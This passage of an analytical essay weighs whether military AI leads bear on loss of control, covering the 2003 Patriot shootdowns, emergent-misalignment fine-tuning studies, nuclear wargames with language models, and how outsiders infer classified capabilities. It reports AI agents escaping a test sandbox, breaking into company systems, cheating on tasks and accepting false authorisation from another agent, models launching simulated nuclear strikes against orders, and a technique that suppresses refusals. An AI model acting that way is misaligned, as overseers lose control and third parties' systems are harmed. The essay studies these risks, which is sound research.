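3. So narrow military systems are dangerous because of misuse, accidents and escalation, and a state's lead in them has no bearing on loss of control.

Whether loss of control requires broad planning depends on how long it lasts. If a missile battery fires at the wrong aircraft before anyone can intervene, its operators have briefly lost control of it, even though no planning was involved. Sceptics usually mean something more lasting, such as a system that hides what it is doing or copies itself to other computers, which does seem to require broad planning.

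The claim about jammers and detectors is true of specialised systems. A detector can't stop an engineer from switching it off, and even a jammer that learns can only choose which radio signals to send. But armed forces also get narrow capabilities from general-purpose models, as the NSA reportedly does with Mythos, and those models can plan.

The conclusion also treats each system in isolation. Training a general model for a military task might change how it behaves on other tasks, and a skill that is harmless in a jammer might be dangerous in a system with broader abilities.

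### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April another hit a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar without hurting anyone.

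A British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working, and the battery could not communicate well with other units that might have corrected the mistake.

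In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in this war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, so a test with 1,000 flights would probably not have revealed the problem.

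The Patriot used conventional software, not a model trained on data, so a system can act too fast for its operators to stop it even without modern AI. Learning systems could make the problem worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a faulty sensor could lead such a system to pick a lethal target, and that its operator could be unable to override it in time.

Giving people more time to judge a warning can help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recalls the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz also expect competition to push armed forces to replace human operators with faster machines, which would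 leave fewer people able to question a false warning as Petrov did.

These cases show that a narrow system can act outside its operators' control, but not that it can remain outside it. The Patriots did not hide their mistakes or prevent commanders from changing the rules for firing, so "accident" describes the shootdowns better than "loss of control". The remedy is more time, better identification and less authority to fire automatically.

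### When narrow training changes a model's wider behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money, or argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Nothing in the training data was about these subjects. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

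They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), so flawed code alone doesn't explain it. It seems to matter that the model was quietly harming someone who had asked for help. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a possible reason why the misalignment spreads to other subjects. Different harmful datasets seem to push models towards the same internal pattern of general misalignment, which may be easier for them to learn than misbehaving on a single subject.

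The original rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the model's answers to them were interesting. The rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6 per cent, which is the better estimate of how often the model gives misaligned answers.

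Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. They gave one of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, a sentence to complete about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The completion was "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code, and "end the friendship" after training on secure code.

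Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than the model trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Stopping early didn't work for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned early in training. But many of the test questions were about harm and safety, so some of those models' answers may have been more of the reckless advice they had just learned to give.

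Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 training datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They scored the change in each behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen's score may be low because the training method left much of its unusual design untouched.

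Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more vulnerable, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. These findings seem to disagree, but the two open models that consistently became misaligned in the first study had more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the second had 70 billion. The studies agree fairly well on insecure code. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although discrimination increased on the researchers' own broader test.

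In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. An agency might therefore be able to detect some of the danger before fine-tuning a model.

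Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind with military data. The effect probably depends on what the data teaches. Training a model to label tanks or transcribe radio traffic should be fairly safe, because neither task involves betraying the user. Writing malware for an officer who openly asked for it resembles writing the insecure code requested for teaching, which had no effect. Writing messages to deceive a foreign official is harder to classify, because the model is deceiving someone else on its operator's behalf. An agency that trained a large model on years of such messages would be taking an unmeasured risk.

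### Hacking skill and the breaches of 2026

Hacking would help a model avoid correction or pursue a goal its operators hadn't approved. The model could obtain passwords, switch off monitoring or move to another computer. Target recognition and radar jamming would help it much less, so of the narrow abilities that states want, hacking has the most direct connection to loss of control.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models with this skill going beyond their task. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models got out, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, and entered systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this without being told to, mostly to find answers to the test.

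Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI attributes the incident in part to the agents' persistence on such tasks and to training that had rewarded earlier cheating. The agents also adopted goals from each other. One doubted whether it should attack a real company's systems, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead without the authority to give one. Other agents refused to take part.

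This was a temporary loss of control in the ordinary sense of the term. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July, more than a week after the agents regained internet access, and then stopped them. OpenAI's main monitoring system wasn't running on these tests, but the company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

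Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that other companies' models, including Anthropic's and Meta's, also reached real systems in tests. These cases show that hacking skill in a general model can turn an ordinary flaw, such as cheating on a test, into a break-in. They all arose in civilian companies, so they are not evidence that military use makes such behaviour more likely.

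An agency might create similar conditions on purpose. It would want a model that persists on hard targets, works without asking for help and doesn't refuse to break into systems. It would also have reasons to be careful, since an agent that entered the wrong country's network could expose an operation or start a crisis. There is no public information on whether agencies monitor their agents better than OpenAI monitored its tests.

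### Models that refuse less

Companies train most public models to refuse some requests about weapons and violence, which makes them awkward for soldiers to use. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, tested 31 public models. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that might be refused as unsafe. The share answered ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

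Military training alone barely changed how often one of EdgeRunner's own models refused the questions. The company had built it from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which refused 97.0 per cent of them, and the military version refused 96.7 per cent. EdgeRunner then used a separate technique to suppress refusals directly, and the share of questions answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent. Performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent on average.

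This is weak evidence that military fine-tuning does not change a model's wider conduct. The researchers measured refusals and skill, not whether the model had become deceptive or hostile on other subjects. They also started from a model that may be unusually resistant to such changes. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained gpt-oss-20b on insecure code, it behaved slightly better than the version trained on secure code.

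A model that refuses less mainly increases the danger of misuse, because it will help its operator with more things, including things the operator shouldn't be doing. The connection with loss of control is less direct. At OpenAI, some agents judged the break-in wrong and left the group or tried to stop it. If the technique that stops a model from refusing a soldier also weakens that kind of judgement, an agency would lose a safeguard it might want. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test this.

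Outside testing is also harder for military models. EdgeRunner keeps its tests of military skill private for national security reasons, though members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them. By contrast, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident and published their own report. Outsiders may test the versions that the largest labs adapt for agencies, but little about this is public. Even if they do, fewer people can check the results, and the researchers best able to fix a flaw may not learn of it if it shows up only in secret work.

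### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Escalation can happen even when humans remain in control of a system, if a commander follows bad advice or another country mistakes a machine's error for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz cite policy researcher Chris Meserole's warning that such an accident would be very hard to defuse. The country responsible might be unable to explain why its system failed or to promise that it wouldn't happen again.

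Most experiments have tested the advice. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries while another model simulated the consequences. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This disobedience bears on loss of control as well as escalation, though it occurred only in a simulation.

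*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer, more realistic game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

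At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. Payne's results by model count each side of a game separately, so there are 14 for each:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
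| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two accidents) |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side back down only 25 per cent of the time. Payne told Axios, "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. A safety test without time pressure might therefore have missed its most dangerous behaviour. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

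Some of the aggression came from the design of the games. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and one storyline warned the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so a model that played its part well would take risks. Accidents also occurred in 86 per cent of games and may have pushed some towards nuclear use.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) produced the closest follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a collaboration between CSIS and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

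The rate below 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent are closer than they look, because the first is per question and the second is per game, with about 31 decisions in each game. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, and a chance of roughly 9 per cent per decision would be enough to produce 95 per cent. Models in a long game also respond to each other's attacks, which a single question can't capture. The studies still differ, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both.

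Jensen and colleagues found the models unreliable, too. They asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not know. The answers also depended on the country the model was advising, with nuclear options making up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that language can matter as well, with some models recommending a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

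Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide data about models, not about crises between people. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

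Their objection is a good reason not to use these games to predict wars, but a weaker reason to ignore them, since an army that plans to ask a model for advice needs data about models. A bigger problem is that the games differ from how a model would probably be deployed. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would most likely draft options for a staff. None of these experiments measured whether such a draft changes what commanders do. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same crisis, only one with a model's advice, and comparing their decisions.

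### Which systems bear on which risk

The sceptical argument is right about specialised systems and wrong about some of the general models that armed forces now use for narrow tasks.

| System | Misuse | Accident and escalation | Lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised detector, jammer or guidance program | Serious, if people choose unlawful targets | Serious, when it acts faster than people can check | Almost none by itself |
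| General model that only gives advice | Helps plan harmful operations | Unstable or aggressive recommendations | Small while people carry out the actions |
| General model fine-tuned on military data | Larger if it refuses less | Depends on its role | Unknown |
| General model that can hack and has network access | Serious | Could enter the wrong network | The most direct risk |

A state would therefore add little to the risk of lasting loss of control by being years ahead in jamming, but much more by being the first to run persistent hacking agents inside foreign networks, even if it had bought the model from a lab.

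### Testing the effect of military training

Researchers could fill the gap on fine-tuning without secret data. They could use open models, including at least two with more than 200 billion parameters, since training on insecure code has had its most consistent effects on models of that size. They would fine-tune several copies of each model, each on a different dataset. One dataset would cover honest analysis, such as identifying vehicles and summarising intercepted messages, and another would cover deception and sabotage of a fictional enemy.

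Domingues and colleagues' method of matched controls would help here. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they matched every model trained on bad answers with one trained on good answers to the same questions. In the military version, the control for a request to deceive an enemy official might be a request to write the same person an honest message. Half the deceptive requests should include an explanation that a lawful authority had approved the operation, and half should not. If the explanation works as the teaching requests did for insecure code, agencies would have a simple safeguard.

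The researchers should also train each model on insecure code. If that had no effect, they could not conclude much if the military data had no effect either. They would need several training runs for each dataset, because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one run but not the other. They would also need many questions. If the rate of misaligned answers rose from 1 to 2 per cent, 720 answers from each group would include about 7 misaligned ones in the first and 14 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

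Asking the models questions would not be enough, because a model can give alarming answers and still do its job properly, or give reassuring answers and misbehave. The testers should also give each model long tasks in a simulated network, some of them impossible, and record whether it exceeds its permissions, accepts false authorisation from another agent or ignores an instruction to stop. If models trained on deception did these things more often than their controls, military fine-tuning would itself be a source of loss-of-control risk. If they did not, but models trained on insecure code did, agencies could worry less about what a model learns from their data and more about the access they give it. An agency could then repeat the test with a model trained on its real data and publish only the difference from the control.

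## Can outsiders detect a classified lead?

Nearly all tests of who leads require an agency's cooperation. Without it, journalists, academics, rival governments and AI companies have to infer a secret capability from the traces it leaves. Several kinds of trace are good evidence that a programme exists, but few show how well it works.

### Why silence is weak evidence

An agency's silence is weaker evidence of a hidden lead than people sometimes assume, because agencies keep quiet about most things, including their failures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agency has a lead in some field, and that the chance of it keeping quiet is 90 per cent if it has one and 60 per cent if it doesn't. Its silence would then raise the chance that it has a lead from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

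In 1,000 such cases, 100 agencies would have a lead, and 90 of those would be silent. Of the 900 without a lead, 540 would be silent too. So 90 of the 630 silent agencies would have a lead, which means hearing nothing should raise the estimated chance of a lead only from 10 to about 14 per cent.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Silence is 1.5 times as likely with a lead as without one, so it raises the odds of a lead from 1:9 to 1.5:9. A trace ten times as likely with a lead as without one would instead raise the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 per cent.

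| Trace | What it can reveal | What it usually can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and budgets | Which tasks an agency pays for, and roughly how much | Whether the product works, or what the agency buys in secret |
| Patents | A method and its filing date | Inventions under a secrecy order, or whether anyone uses the method |
| Job advertisements | The skills and security clearances an agency wants | Whether the people it hired succeeded |
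| Researchers who stop publishing | That a subject has become sensitive | How far the work has got |
| Changed standards | That an agency wants people to stop using something | Why |
| Captured equipment | Hardware and software that outsiders can test | Software that runs elsewhere, or newer versions |
| Attacked systems | A technique that someone really used | Attacks that nobody noticed, and often who was responsible |
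| Leaks | An agency's own records, sometimes with test results | Whatever the leaker couldn't see |

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how close the Americans were to having one. A similar gap in AI publications is weaker evidence of a classified project, because companies also withhold research to protect their business.

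An order to stop research can leak too. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report from 30 November that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. The NSA issued its public warning two days later. According to VandeHei, the labs and the government had kept the matter secret since the summer. If so, even a secret shared between several companies and agencies can last for months.

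Budgets are most useful for detecting abilities that need expensive machines. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA's work on quantum computers was part of a $79.7 million programme, a very small part of the agency's budget. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) took this as a sign that the NSA was not close to a practical quantum computer. The same reasoning would fail for a mathematical discovery like the one James Ellis made at GCHQ, which cost almost nothing.

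### What Chinese military contracts show

The Chinese military publishes notices of many of its purchases, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used them to study its interest in AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Private companies and universities won many of them, alongside state-owned defence firms.

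Procurement notices are good evidence of what Chinese units want and who supplies them. They also count against the idea that a few secret state laboratories do all the work. But a notice for a target-recognition system would look the same whether the system finds 30 or 90 per cent of targets, and the most sensitive purchases may never be announced.

Purchases can mislead outsiders about how well a military's AI works. A Chinese analyst who followed Project Maven's contracts, for example, would have seen steady growth, but not how poorly its detectors performed in Ukraine.

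Purchases are better evidence when they reveal a gap in the buyer's own capabilities, as the Pentagon's agreements for commercial models did. Renewals are more informative than first orders because a unit that has used a system for two years knows whether it works. However, the unit may renew a poor system if it has no alternative.

### What one file revealed about Flame

Flame was spyware that security researchers found on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. It recorded keystrokes, screens and conversations, and spread by posing as a Windows update. Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Israel had built it together.

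To pass as an update, Flame needed a signature that Windows would accept as Microsoft's. One of Microsoft's licensing services still relied on MD5, a method that turns a file of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint. The service signed only the fingerprint, so an attacker who had two files with the same fingerprint could get a signature for the harmless one and attach it to the other.

Suppose a number's fingerprint is its remainder after division by 97. An attacker wants a harmless request that starts with 1200 and a forgery that starts with 5300, and can choose the last two digits of each. The numbers 120,078 and 530,000 both leave a remainder of 89, so a signature on that fingerprint is valid for both. Cryptographers call this a chosen-prefix collision because the attacker chooses how each file begins. Finding one for MD5 takes far more work, but Marc Stevens and his colleagues had published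 a method in 2007 and released a program for it in June 2009.

Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, had Flame's forged certificate but not its harmless twin. The part of a file that forces a collision has a distinctive structure, which let his software reconstruct the twin's matching part. He expected to find his own attack but found an unpublished variant. The attackers had apparently made the collision in February 2010. Stevens thought they had probably started developing their method before June 2009, because after that they could have downloaded his.

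Stevens called the design of Flame's collision attack "world-class cryptanalysis". In a closer study, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens saw considerable expertise but "no indications at all of superior techniques". They estimated that each collision took about 2<sup>49.3</sup> MD5 calculations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. The published attack needed about 2<sup>44.55</sup> calculations, so Flame's took roughly 27 times as much computation.

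Flame's makers might have had a better attack and kept it hidden. Fillinger and Stevens doubted this, because nobody publicly knew at the time that a collision could reveal the method used to make it, and anyone worried about that could have used the public program. An anonymous reviewer of their paper also suggested an upper limit on the makers' resources. A search that needed no new mathematics would have taken about 2<sup>64.85</sup> calculations, some 48,000 times as many as the Flame attack. If the makers had had enough computing power for that, they would have had little reason to invent a new attack.

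Outsiders learned the method, its cost, an approximate date and a limit on the budget from a single file. A contract notice would have shown far less. But Flame had been active since at least 2010, and perhaps 2007, before anyone found it. Its makers were ahead in using such an attack secretly, although the file is poor evidence that they were ahead in the mathematics.

A captured AI system could be just as informative if the model is stored on the drone or infected computer itself. Researchers could copy the model and measure its accuracy, unless its owner had encrypted it, as Ukrainian companies do. If a larger model ran on the agency's own machines, the victim could examine only the network traffic.

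### Whether the NSA already knew

When labs told the US government in 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had known about them for years. Their main evidence is that the agency changed its list of approved algorithms in 2015.

The change concerned elliptic curve cryptography. A computer starts from an agreed point on a curve, takes a secret number of steps and publishes where it ends up. An eavesdropper has to work out the number of steps. If there are *n* possibilities, the best publicly known method takes about √*n* operations, which is about 2<sup>128</sup> for a standard curve called P-256 and 2<sup>192</sup> for the larger P-384.

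Before 2015 the NSA approved the elliptic curve P-256 for information up to Secret and required P-384 for Top Secret. In August 2015 it dropped P-256 and advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves to save their money for post-quantum methods. Yet its *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* allowed RSA with a 3,072-bit key for Top Secret information. The best public attack on such a key takes about 2<sup>128</sup> operations, about the same as the best public attack on P-256.

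Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Menezes considered whether a secret attack could explain the difference. If the NSA had a method that took only the cube root of *n* operations, breaking P-256 would take about 2<sup>85</sup> operations, which a rich state might manage. Breaking P-384 would take 2<sup>128</sup>, the same as breaking the RSA key. Bernstein and Lange had published a cube-root method in 2013, but for P-256 it first needs about 2<sup>171</sup> operations, more than the ordinary attack, so the NSA would have needed a version with far less initial computation.

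Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, made the fullest case that the NSA already knew of the attack. In December 2026 the agency still accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. New attacks tend to improve, so an agency that had learned of this one only a few weeks earlier would have had little reason to trust P-384, the larger curve. Wang thinks the NSA trusted the curve because the agency had studied the attack for years. According to Wang, Menezes now suspects this too.

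The argument works only if the labs have found a weakness in 256-bit curves, which neither they nor the government have confirmed. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers the weakness from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) replies that earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the new advice would probably name them with or without an attack. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily weak.

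The 2015 change also has innocent explanations. Leichter (2016), in *NSA's FAQs Demystify the Demise of Suite B*, pointed out that computers had become fast enough for the NSA to drop the lower Secret level and use the Top Secret level for everything. That explains why the agency dropped P-256, but not why it set a lower standard for RSA. The timing may explain the RSA standard. Pomcor's *NSA's FAQs Demystify the Demise of Suite B* noted that the change came two months before a deadline to stop using RSA, and the NSA said that some old systems would stay in use longer than it had planned.

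Koblitz and Menezes gave other reasons for doubt. Reports on the Snowden documents gave no evidence that the NSA was better than outsiders at attacking elliptic curves or RSA. The agency had also promoted curves for over two decades and used them to protect American secrets, which would have been reckless if it knew how to break them. The NSA might have expected ordinary progress to weaken P-256 eventually, or wanted to distance itself from curves after a scandal over one of its standards. Cryptography Engineering's *A riddle wrapped in a curve* agreed that a modest secret advance would threaten P-256 first, but saw "no reason to believe" that such an advance was the cause.

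Past suspicions about NSA standards have a mixed record:

- In 1995 the agency made a small, unexplained change to SHA, a fingerprint method it had proposed two years earlier. About a decade later, outsiders found a fast attack that worked on the original but not on the revised version.
- In 2007 two Microsoft researchers noticed that whoever chose the constants in a standard random-number generator, Dual EC, might be able to predict its output. The Snowden documents later indicated that the NSA had put in such a back door.
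- Many people distrusted the unexplained starting numbers from which the NSA had generated P-256 and similar curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) found that they were just timestamps.

Bayes' rule can show how much the 2015 change might raise the estimated chance of a secret attack. If that chance was 10 per cent beforehand, and the change was three times as likely if an attack existed as if none did, the chance rises to 25 per cent. If the lack of any sign in the Snowden documents was half as likely with an attack as without one, the chance then falls to about 14 per cent. These ratios are guesses. Someone who thinks the agency would have kept such an attack out of any files Snowden could reach would barely lower the estimate from 25 per cent.

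Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can answer the question. But outsiders will have much better evidence if the labs publish their method. If it is a cube-root attack that leaves P-384 at about 2<sup>128</sup>, it would look as if the people who wrote the 2015 list knew about it. If it makes breaking P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA practical, the NSA probably didn't know about it, because the agency had approved both for its most sensitive information.

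### Why monitoring computing power would miss small models

Some researchers have proposed that states monitor the chips and data centres used for AI, so that nobody can secretly train a very powerful model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They include security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology.

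Even if all this monitoring worked, it would miss most narrow military models because they take too little computation to train. A common threshold for a large training run is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, less than 1/800,000 of the threshold. One leading chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would finish in about three and a half days.

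Adapting a model can take even less computing. Fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of intercepted messages would take about 29 hours on one such chip, or under four hours on eight. A monitor might have recorded the company's original training run, but that record would not show what an agency did with the model later.

A secret search with an existing model could also be cheap. Mythos's attack on HAWK took about $100,000 of computing, which would be hard to notice in a large data centre. Monitoring would be much better at catching a state that was building a model to rival the frontier labs', since that would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity.

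Fujimoto and Benz explain why arms control offers no easy substitute. Under a treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts on both sides could check that measurement, but no accepted instrument can measure what an AI system can do. Advances in AI can also happen in small laboratories and computing clusters, which are harder to find than a missile factory.

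Inspectors could still test a model if a state handed it over, but the state could hand over a weaker version or withhold the secret recordings needed for a fair test.

### Bluff and exaggeration

Some states want outsiders to believe they have a lead when they don't. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign guests more than once, and American estimates of the fleet grew far too large. American spy planes later photographed Soviet airfields and analysts counted the bombers, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the AI models inside can do.

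A government that shows off a drone or a jammer may frighten an enemy and win export orders, and the weapon will probably still work afterwards. But revealing an exploit or a code-breaking method is likely to make it useless, because the enemy will install a fix or change the cipher. Public claims are therefore more likely to overstate leads in weapons and to leave out leads in hacking and code-breaking.

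An agency could also exaggerate a threat to waste a rival's money. One theory Koblitz and Menezes considered was that the NSA exaggerated the threat from quantum computers in a 2015 statement to goad Russia and China into an expensive race. They presented no direct evidence for it, and an agency that sincerely feared quantum computers would have issued much the same statement.

Companies and officials who want larger budgets have reasons to believe that a rival is ahead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that hype, vague definitions and unverifiable claims have made AI's military value hard to judge. The paper is about safety standards, but the same problem applies to secret programmes. If a contractor would announce a "cognitive" jammer whether or not it worked, the announcement is no evidence that it does. An admission of failure,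 like Colonel Fenner's remark that cognitive electronic warfare wasn't there yet, is stronger evidence because fewer people have a reason to invent one.

### People with access

Legislators can hear secrets that journalists can't, but they may repeat them inaccurately. Senator Warner's claim about Mythos and classified systems alerted the public to a real test, but may have overstated the result. A committee would learn more if it could bring its own cleared specialists and ask for error rates.

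Auditors can more easily find that an agency lacks a test than confirm that a secret system works. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure progress on its project to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. If the Pentagon lacked such a framework, its claims of progress deserve some scepticism.

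Whistleblowers and leakers can supply an agency's own records. The SKYNET slides that Snowden leaked included false-alarm rates, which agencies almost never publish. But insiders usually see only part of their agency's work. Koblitz and Menezes reported that the 2015 announcement surprised even researchers in the NSA's defensive branch. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the 2026 discoveries have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

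AI companies have some access too, but they can't see what an agency does with a copy of their model on its classified network. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA can therefore measure much of a lab's lead, but labs have no similar way to measure the NSA's.

A government could let outsiders check its record later without revealing its secrets now. Every month, an agency would write down what it could do in each field, with test scores, and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document. Once the secrets no longer mattered, it would release the document, and anyone could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the text. Publishing a fingerprint every month would avoid showing when a discovery happened.

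The agency would have to use a modern fingerprint method, because with MD5 it could prepare two documents with the same fingerprint, much as Flame's makers did. It could also write several contradictory documents and later release the most flattering, so a cleared auditor would have to confirm that the agency wrote only one document each month and that the scores in it came from real tests. If the NSA had done this in 2015, it could now settle the question about P-256 by releasing one old document.
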